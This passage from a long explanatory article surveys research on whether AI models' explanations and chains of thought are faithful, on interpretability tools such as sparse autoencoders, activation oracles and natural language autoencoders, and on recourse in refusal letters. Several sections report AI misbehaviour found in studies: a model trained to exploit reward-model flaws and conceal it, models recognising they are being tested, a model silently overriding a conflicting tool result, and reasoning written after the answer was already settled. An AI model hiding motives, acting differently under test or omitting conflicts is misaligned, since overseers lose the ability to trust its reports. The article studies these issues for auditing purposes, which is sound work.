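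A principle of not intervening can't explain both choices. A preference for sparing women could explain them, since the men died each time, but each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part. Even so, a reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice for either model.

Ethics was the weakest domain. The average NSG was 6% for the car dilemmas and 43% for diabetes. For six of the models, the observers did worse on the dilemmas when they were given the explanations than when they weren't. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in many ways, so the subject may not be the cause of the difference in scores. If the pattern carries over to allocation, a model's explanation will reveal more about its medical prediction than about its value judgement, which nobody can check against outcomes.

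Explanations can also leave out a sensitive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her executive job as the main reason. When the record described a Black, divorced woman with the same job, hours and education, Claude predicted that she earned less. The first explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because race and marital status changed together, the pair can't show which one mattered. Across the income data, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but were more common when education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated facts, rather than hiding their use of sensitive ones.

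A model can explain its answer faithfully and still be wrong. No model got more than 61% of the heart disease cases right. The models also rated their own confidence, and across all the datasets with known answers, they were right in 57% of high-confidence cases and 68% of the rare low-confidence ones. Yet explanations helped observers predict a model's answers more when the model was confident, so the confidence rating was a better guide to how useful the explanation would be than to whether the answer was right.

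### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A model has sometimes already settled on its answer when its chain of thought begins, even though the text looks like a record of the model working the answer out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning partway and made the model answer at once. They also trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and they asked another language model whether the unfinished text had reached an answer.

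On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the other language model could find it in the text. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to such questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% throughout.

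On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods started close to guessing and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer. Changes of mind in the text were also partly genuine. On the general-knowledge questions, they were less than half as frequent in the 215 confident answers as in the others.

If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasons, the written reasons can't have produced the answer, so a reader can't treat them as a record of how the model decided. They may still be true, because the model may have relied on the same considerations before it wrote them down.

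The strongest evidence that a model's stated reasons can be its real ones comes from Xin (2026), *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps. Without writing down the steps, no model Xin tested could reliably handle four or more swaps. If the first step swaps boxes 1 and 2, the correct order is B, A, C, D. Xin replaced one such line in the model's own working with a wrong order, such as C, A, B, D, and let the model continue. Qwen3-14B's final answer followed the false line 97% to 100% of the time.

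A model's answer depends on its written reasoning in some tasks but not others, and it isn't obvious which kind of task the ward's ranking is. Calculating each patient's gain in years of life takes several steps, but a model could rank patients by general impression without any. A hospital that runs its own model could test this by stopping the reasoning after the first paragraph and asking for the ranking. If it nearly always matches the ranking the model gives after its full reasoning, the later paragraphs aren't producing it.

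Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can be incomplete. The words "care home" could lower the model's starting estimate of B's chances, and the model might then work carefully through those chances without ever mentioning the words.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A hospital might only want to catch certain problems, such as rankings swayed by a colleague's opinion in the notes, and not need a full account of how the model decided. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor, human or machine, can use the model's text or answer to detect it more accurately than a simple baseline. They use two case studies to argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa.

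In one experiment, a model looked for security flaws in computer code. Changing its activations along a direction linked to "identifies a flaw" altered its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning reflected the computation. But three language models acting as a jury judged the analyses poorly, even though they had the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. Their verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, while always voting "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a well-written account of a memory error that couldn't happen.

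The other study used questions with a false hint from an authority such as a Stanford professor. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into answers the hint had changed and answers it hadn't. But the final answers alone would have been enough to do this, since every changed answer matched the hint. Most of the chains of thought mentioned the authority, but seven attempts to find where the hint acted inside the model failed. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the written reasons were the real ones.

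Both studies are small and use models that are no longer among the best, and a stronger jury might well have done better. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues found the same separation in a different way, by training models to write shorter chains of thought. NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method they used, while a monitor could usually still detect when a user's views or a misleading medical hint had changed the answer.

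NSG fell mainly because the models became less consistent. Before training, one model diagnosed diabetes in every patient with diabetic glucose levels and almost nobody else, and its chain of thought correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it still named glucose, but it also diagnosed diabetes in about half of the patients with borderline levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. Its NSG on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

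Detection did get worse under the strictest length limit. Some models stopped mentioning the medical hint, while others presented it as agreement, writing for instance that colleagues had "correctly" identified the answer. A monitor that searched only for the word "colleagues" would find such mentions but provide little evidence of whether the hint affected the answer.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a chain of thought should list each link between the model's computation and that claim, and mark each link as tested or assumed. In their example, a university checks whether a tutoring assistant defers to authority. The evidence from the second study would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

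### What developers disclose

A hospital can't learn much about a model's faithfulness from the company that made it. In 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card (a model's safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable tests dedicated to faithfulness. Companies have since published more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and rated all three "partial" on faithfulness.

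- Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking from an automated audit. Its latest cards show that the problem persists but is less common in its more powerful models.
- OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the chain of thought is less faithful in some situations than that of an earlier model.
- Google DeepMind doesn't regularly report faithfulness tests in its safety reports, though it has published separate research on the subject.

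Davies and Bearman want companies to report a set of tests, because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in different ways. Planted hints can reveal reasons that the model made up to fit an answer it had already reached. Cutting or altering the chain of thought shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording it while keeping its meaning can reveal whether the exact words carry hidden information, because the model's performance would drop if they did. None of the three companies publishes a full set. They also use different methods, so a hospital can't compare their scores. Outsiders rarely have the original chains of thought they would need to repeat the tests.

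OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without a chain of thought. This limits how far Xin's result applies, because the answer is sure to depend on the written steps only when the model can't do the task without them. These disclosures all concern the chain of thought, but the clinician in the ward sees only two sentences written for her.

### What the clinician may infer from the two sentences

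The clinician can treat the sentence "Patient B's age makes a good outcome unlikely" as a clue about the model. It implies that a younger B would rank higher, which she can check by changing B's age in the input and running the model again. In medical tasks, such explanations have usually helped observers predict a model's answers.

She can't treat the sentence as a fact about B, who is the most likely of the five to survive with a ventilator. If the model put B last because it wrongly predicts that old patients will die, its explanation is faithful but its prediction is wrong. She also can't assume that age was the only reason. The care home or a doctor's remark might have mattered too, and their absence from a two-sentence explanation is very weak evidence that they didn't. Even if age was the only reason, it isn't something B or B's daughter could change.

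The other sentence, "Patients E and C have the best prospects of benefiting from ventilation", is less useful because "benefiting" could mean two things. The sentence is true if it means gaining extra years of life, but false if it means gaining a better chance of survival, since B gains the most on that measure and E is tied for the smallest gain. If E's record also mentioned an illness that would leave E only 12 years to live after recovery, with the same chances of surviving the present crisis, E's expected gain would drop from 18 years to 3.6. A model that ranks by years of life would then move E from first place to last, but a model that ranks by chance of survival would leave E where it was. The clinician can't tell from the sentence which would happen, so she learns almost nothing about the value judgement behind the ranking.

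The hospital could measure how much such explanations help before anyone has to rely on them. It could take several hundred past cases, change a fact or two in each, and ask its own clinicians to predict who would get a ventilator, with and without the model's explanations. This would also fill a gap in the research by Mayne and colleagues, who used only language models as observers. The hospital should separately score the cases where the decision changed, because a good average could hide explanations that mislead in those cases. It should also change facts that affect only the value judgement, such as the number of years E has left.

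## Reading a model's internal computation

The two sentences the clinician sees may leave out why the model ranked B last, and a behavioural audit finds only the reasons somebody thinks to test. Researchers can also look for the reasons in the model's activations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital would have to run a model with public weights or rely on the company that made the model.

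### Why a single activation is hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes thousands of numbers for each token, together called an activation. The numbers are hard to interpret individually because a concept such as old age usually affects many of them, and each number responds to many concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, add that a concept typically combines a huge number of the network's units, each with its own mathematical step, so it is hard to trace how the network uses the concept.

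A toy case shows the difficulty. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the model used three patterns:

- old age: (1, 0)
- low oxygen: (0, 1)
- care home: (0.7, 0.7)

An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could mean that the notes mention a care home, or that the patient is fairly old and fairly short of oxygen. When a model represents more concepts than its activation has numbers, the numbers alone don't determine which concepts are present.

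Researchers have four main tools for finding or describing such patterns, or features.

| Tool | Input | Output | What its training rewards | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A short list of features and their strengths | Rebuilding the activation from few features | An accurate copy, with features that people can label |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and one answer | A diagram of which features affected which | Nothing of its own, since it uses features that another tool has found | Changing a feature inside the model changes the answer as the graph predicts |
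| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Matching answers that researchers already know | Right answers to new kinds of question |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | One activation | A few short passages of text | Text from which a second model can rebuild the activation | An accurate copy, and text that helps people investigate the model |

### Sparse autoencoders

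A sparse autoencoder handles ambiguous activations by preferring the reading that needs the fewest features. It is a small network, and in a common version researchers train it to minimise

‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here h is the activation, the d's are patterns that the autoencoder learns, and the a's are their strengths, which can't be negative. The first part measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its size. In the toy case, both readings rebuild (0.7, 0.7) perfectly, but "care home" needs a total strength of only 1, while old age and low oxygen need 0.7 each, or 1.4 in total. The autoencoder therefore uses the "care home" feature, which would be a mistake for a patient who really is fairly old and fairly short of oxygen.

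Training produces features without labels, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the passages where it is most active and working out what they have in common. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that a feature that seems to represent a concept can be inactive in some cases where the concept is present. So if a feature labelled "care home" were inactive for B, an auditor couldn't conclude that the model had ignored the care home.

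These methods also produce far too much output. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole reply before looking for features. In one example, a small model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest token-by-token features were about digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaging loses detail, though. A language model could pick the right passage out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using the token-by-token ones. Averaging over a patient's notes might lose the two words that decided the case.

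### Attribution graphs

A list of the features in an activation doesn't show which of them produced the answer. An attribution graph estimates this for a single answer, using the rate at which each later quantity would change if an earlier feature changed slightly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from the testing of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which was already active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the sum itself and relied on its own answer. A hospital would want to know if a model had overridden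 a laboratory result in the same way.

A ranking of five patients from pages of notes has many more possible influences to trace than the sum, which has one answer and one conflicting number. The graph can include only the influences that the underlying features capture.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Researchers at Anthropic trained oracles on three kinds of task with known answers: describing instructions that only the other model had seen (to act like a pirate, for instance), answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a given point. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tests that involved uncovering something a model had learned in later training.

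An auditor who asked an oracle why B came last would get a fluent answer even if the activations didn't contain the reason. An oracle can draw conclusions that the other model never drew. For example, if a model's activations encode several clues about a user, the oracle might combine them and answer that the user is Irish. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) discusses a related problem, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. An oracle that recovered "71" and "ventilator" from B's activations could guess from those words alone that age counted against B.

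It would help to know when an oracle is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested ways to tell, using models trained to hide one of 20 secret words. Four oracles had to name the word from the models' activations, in 6,000 trials for each way of measuring confidence.

- Asking the oracle for a confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident, on average, when it was wrong.
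- Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the top answer came up worked best when the oracle answered in its own words. In one pair of trials, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but the right one came up in 75% of the repeats and the wrong one in 10%.
- Making the oracle choose from the 20 words worked best of all. It raised accuracy from between 22% and 43% to between 53% and 65%, and the more confident half of the answers were right at least nine times out of ten.

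Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers that at least eight of ten repeats agreed on. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded four-fifths of the answers.

These methods suit an auditor who already has a list of possible reasons for the decision, which in the ward might be age, kidney disease and the care home. But an oracle that has to choose from a list will choose something even if the real reason isn't on it. Repetition doesn't need a list, but it can't detect guessing when the oracle makes the same plausible guess every time.

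### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, in May 2026. An NLA describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study (the reconstructor has only the earlier layers). Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activation, h, at one token.
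2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write several descriptions of it.
3. Give each description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which turns it into an activation, ĥ.
4. Reward each description with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that a smaller error earns a higher reward.
5. Adjust the verbalizer to make the better descriptions more likely, and the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

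For example, if h is the pair of numbers (0.8, 0.6) and the reconstructor turns "an elderly patient" into (1, 0), the error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If it turns "an elderly, breathless patient" into (0.6, 0.8), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the longer description scores higher. No step compares the description with the patient's record or with what the model does next.

Researchers report progress as the share of the variation in activations that the round trip recovers:

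1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This first training gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. They acknowledge that starting from one model's guesses about another's thoughts introduces unknown biases.

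NLAs helped researchers trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. However, they may not have needed this clue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older models only a description of the fault. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in six of ten tries, and the other did so in all ten.

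NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate around 500 tokens of description for each activation. If the five patients' notes came to 1,000 words, or perhaps 1,300 tokens, describing the activation at every token in a single layer would take about 650,000 tokens of text for one ranking, which is as long as several novels.

### Finding a planted motive

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal something a model conceals comes from an auditing test. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 such flaws and to hide this. An AI agent acting as auditor then had to find the one motive behind all the odd behaviour.

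According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without NLAs, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLAs helped auditors connect the odd behaviours to a motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. When trained on a later layer, the NLAs mentioned particular flaws but not the motive that linked them.

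The reason behind one ranking is probably harder to find. The planted motive affected dozens of behaviours, so it could turn up in many descriptions. It also stood out, because nothing in a request for a recipe explains a reference to reward models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that something in the prompt usually causes ordinary behaviour. If a description of B's activations mentions a care home, the auditor learns little, because B's notes also mention one.

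### Informative text with mostly false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) evaluated four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One test measured how much a language model could learn from the NLA's description alone, by having it answer questions about the original passage, such as its topic, sentiment or tense. In another test, a language model compared each claim in the description with the passage.

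| Model that the NLA describes | Classification questions the reader got right | Claims the passage didn't support or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by those claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One example shows how both results can be true. A passage gave a performer's stage name and real name. The NLA's description correctly identified the topic as someone's real full name, but every name in the description was made up. A reader relying on it could answer a question about the passage's topic but would misidentify the person.

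Researchers call this kind of invention confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also tried a reward for descriptions that narrow down the range of possible activations. This reward kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the rise in false claims.

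These percentages measure whether claims match the passage that the model read, not whether claims about the model's reasoning are true. A reader can check "The patient lives in Leeds" against B's notes, but there is no such record for "the model considers this patient too old to benefit". The error rate for claims about reasoning could be higher or lower than 75%, and nobody has a general way to measure it. Anthropic warns that the same problem could extend to these claims.

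A false description can survive training because training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a widow in Leeds" for every frail patient, and the reconstructor learned to turn those words into the right activation. The reward would be high even if the patient were a married man in Cardiff. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the reconstruction score is still the main thing NLA users rely on.

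In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to directly reward claims that matched the text and penalise false ones. Doing this during a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout a long training run made them vague and full of hedges. This method, too, can only check claims about the text.

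### Predicting what would change the answer

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation tools help answer questions like the daughter's, about whether a different fact would have changed the result. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries, giving a function's range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 tries, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

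They collected over a thousand such claims about each of two models, half of them false, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA than when it read only the conversation. The NLA descriptions usually included both the fact and the behaviour, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In the ward, that would be like reading that B is elderly and ranks low, without learning whether B's age led to the low rank.

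The tools could only read activations in this test, because changing the activations would have been close to running the experiment itself. A hospital with the same question would edit B's record and run the model again. The negative result matters more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether the model internally represented the case as a possible test. For those questions, an auditor would have to rely on tools that added nothing in a test where researchers could check the answers.

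Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested whether an NLA's text could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and none of the changes they tried raised it further. One explanation they offer is that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

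### A web agent's invented buttons

Researchers can also change activations, and sometimes this corrects a fault they can't explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. The model had to choose each action from a list, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that the page didn't have.

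Before the model had written anything, a probe trained on its activations could often predict whether a step would fail. Given one step that would fail and one that wouldn't, it rated the failing step as riskier 80% of the time. Pushing the activations away from the pattern linked to failure, a technique called steering, corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

Steering lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions. Adjusting the parts of the network that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9% of the failures. The information the model relied on also varied. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same item earlier and could recover it from its own history instead of the list. Aghzal and colleagues call the result a partial explanation, which seems fair.

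In medical triage, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that a model's activations distinguished dangerous cases from safe ones almost perfectly, but its answers lagged more than 50 percentage points behind. Of four methods for changing the activations, only one corrected more errors than it caused, and it fixed fewer than a quarter of the dangerous cases the model had missed. So even if an auditor found an accurate estimate of B's chances in the activations, the model might not have used it in the ranking.

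### Certifying one ranking

Suppose the hospital asks an auditor to certify why the model ranked the patients E, C, A, D, B. The auditor would need a complete account of the mechanism, causal tests of that account, and evidence that it holds for other patients.

A complete mechanism would show how the model got from the five records to the order, including everything that could have changed the order. Nobody has one for a general language model doing a task like this. Researchers have worked out mechanisms for narrow tasks in small networks, such as arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers, but even there they can disagree. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Several mechanisms can also fit a model's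 behaviour equally well, much as several models in a Rashomon set can fit the same patients.

Causal tests do exist. The most common is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another:

effect = score with the copied activation − score without it

The auditor could run the ranking with B's true age, 71, and again with the age changed to 51. Suppose B gets a ventilator in 10% of runs at 71 and 70% at 51. The auditor then copies one activation from the younger run into the older one, and B's rate rises from 10% to 40%. That activation accounts for half of the 60-point effect of age. The auditor should also remove each part of the proposed mechanism in turn to check that it is needed. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of score can change which parts look important, and that altered inputs can push the model into states it would never reach on real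 records.

NLAs allow another causal test, in which the auditor edits the description, has the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and adds the difference to the model's own activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a more demanding test, the model's instructions included a hidden reward for even numbers, and it gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version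 of the model.

Coverage of other cases is missing. If age put B last through a particular mechanism, the auditor should be able to use that mechanism to predict what happens to other patients aged 71, and to B with other facts changed. The closest check on this is the test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which no tool helped. The auditor can measure coverage by changing many records and running the model, but that is a behavioural audit, which doesn't need the activations.

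An auditor using only causal tests could certify a much narrower statement, such as "this activation accounts for half the effect of age on B's chance of a ventilator". That statement would not establish whether the care home also affected B's chance.

### Steady progress or lasting gaps

Part of the case for steady progress is how far the field has come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from 2014, when researchers found edge detectors in an image network, to mid-2024, when sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights. NLAs followed two years later, and within six months Bazzani and Mossing had improved them on most of their tests. Bauer and colleagues raised activation oracles' average score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

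*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports that all eleven open models it examined contain clinical concepts that researchers can locate and that affect the models' answers. If an auditor could find one feature for a patient's chance of survival and another for the patient's remaining years of life, they could reduce only the second for E and see whether E dropped from first place. The result would be direct evidence about the value judgement behind the ranking. Adding a life-shortening illness to E's record is a cruder test, because the illness might also lower the model's estimate of E's chance of surviving the present crisis.

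Activations can also contain information that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing found that a small model could identify an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. An auditor might use this to check whether a model had inferred a patient's origins from the notes. Anthropic's NLA descriptions also showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Researchers can't directly confirm what the model had recognised, but the signs became less common when they made test questions more realistic. A hospital could look for similar signs during an audit with invented patients.

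Explanations may stay partial because finding information in a model does not show how the model uses it. The failures in the web agent and triage studies came from this gap, and better descriptions of single activations may not fix them. Karvonen and colleagues think the causal links might lie in the weights or in interactions between parts of the network, which none of these tools examine. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. The models also keep growing more capable, so researchers have to explain systems that keep changing.

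Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here too, since any account simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Such an account can still be useful if its errors don't affect who gets a ventilator. The auditor needs to know whether anything left out could have changed the ranking, and could measure this by switching off everything outside the proposed mechanism and counting how often the ranking stays the same.

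Partial explanations can therefore improve for years and still not be good enough to certify a ranking. A useful sign that this is changing would be a tool that predicts the effect of editing a record more accurately than a careful reader who sees only the record and the model's answer.

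## Explanations a person can act on or contest

People can use an explanation of a decision about them without knowing everything the model computed. For example, a family turned down for housing wants to know what it could change, or whether the housing authority made a mistake that the family can dispute.

Recourse is a change a person could make to turn a refusal into an approval. An explanation has recourse validity if the person could get an approval by changing the facts it cites. Recourse validity is separate from faithfulness, because an explanation can give a real reason for a refusal and still leave the person no way to reverse it.

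### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Given the rules and the application, the small language model Gemma-4-12B generated an accurate explanation that the family's assets were over the limit, and it cited the correct regulation. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, the authority will refuse it again because it still owns the home.

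This explanation would pass a test of faithfulness, since the assets were a reason for the refusal. An explanation can also have recourse validity without being faithful. A letter that listed every changeable fact in the application as a reason for the refusal would include the right ones, even if most of the others were irrelevant.

Arunkumar V counts an explanation as recourse-valid if

some change to the facts it cites, with all other facts held fixed, turns the refusal into an approval

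What the person asked for also stays fixed, because a student who wants one grant doesn't get recourse by applying for a different one.

A "reason" here is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The family has two reasons against it, the assets and the home. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites nothing from one of the reasons, the family could change everything it does cite and still be refused, because the remaining reason is enough by itself. When the explanation covers every reason, the family can change a fact in each, so some set of changes will work.

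One reason can be enough if the reasons for a refusal overlap. Suppose one rule refuses people with a high income and no children, and another refuses people with a high income and large savings. Someone with all three characteristics could avoid refusal under both rules by having a lower income. An authority can work out from its own rules where reasons overlap before it asks a language model to write any letters.

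### Twenty models and seven rule systems

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that could check every possible case. Three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four controlled access to software. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more reasons, acting on just one of them would almost never reverse it. In the seventh, the reasons overlapped, so acting on any one of them was enough.

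Twenty language models then explained refusals from these systems, and the study scored 141,750 explanations. Checking whether an explanation gave a true reason didn't help to find the ones that gave no recourse. Given one explanation with recourse and one without, the check would have picked the one with recourse 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. When a refusal had only one reason, the same check picked the better explanation 93% of the time for the smaller models. Among explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused.

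Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked the wrong question. Three models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether the reasons were correct. The best judge picked the better explanation 97% of the time when asked whether acting on it would work, but the worst did so only 67% of the time. An authority could use a model to screen its letters this way, but it would first have to test the model on cases with known answers.

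When a refusal had several reasons, the five leading models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. All groups did worse as the number of reasons increased.

| Separate reasons for refusal | Facts a person must change, on average | Small models | Small models asked to name every rule | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
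| 3 | 2.9 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 4.5 | 12% | 43% | 84% |

These figures are an upper limit on how often the advice would work, because the measure gives credit if any change to the cited facts would succeed, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. When Arunkumar V asked three of the small models to tell people exactly what to change, and then made those changes, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to an approval. The best remedy was to have the program work out all the reasons and ask the model only to put them into words. The same three models then gave recourse 95% of the time.

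Short refusal letters make it harder for applicants to act on a decision. According to official US guidance for lenders, giving more than four reasons for a credit refusal is unlikely to help the applicant. But if an applicant fails five rules, each of which is enough for a refusal, a lender could follow this guidance and send a letter listing only four. The applicant could then fix all four problems and still be refused under the fifth rule.

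The study has some weaknesses. A language model identified the facts each explanation cited, although a person who checked 200 explanations agreed with it on 95% of them. The programs simplify the real rules, and nobody tested what refused applicants would do with the explanations. But the central finding follows from the logic of the rules, so it doesn't depend much on these details.

Explaining a black box is harder because nobody can list all its reasons. One of the better models gave recourse in every housing refusal that had several reasons when it could read the rules, but in only 15% of them when it saw just the application and the decision. A language model that explains another system's decisions without seeing its rules has the same limited view. Whoever runs the system can still test a piece of advice by making the suggested change and rerunning the case. If the authority had done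 this before sending its letter, it would have found that the family would be refused again.

### Advice when places are limited

Unlike the housing rules, which compare each family with fixed limits, an allocation decision compares claimants with each other, so advice that is correct when given can fail because of what another claimant does.

Suppose an authority gives two flats to the applicants with the highest scores. Ines has 80 points, Tom has 74 and Ruth has 71, so Ruth misses out. The authority advises Ruth to gain 4 points. If only Ruth improves, she has 75 and takes Tom's place. If Tom gains 4 points too, he has 78, and Ruth gets nothing even though she did what the authority advised. The advice can also fail if Tom stays at 74. If four other refused applicants follow similar advice and reach 75, five people are tied for the second flat.

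Recourse validity doesn't detect this problem, because it holds everything else fixed, including the other applicants. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) tested what happens when other applicants change too, using income and credit data on real people and some invented populations. In most runs, a model scored everyone and accepted the top 40%. Some of the people it refused then improved their scores, within a limit on how much each could change, and the model accepted the top 40% again.

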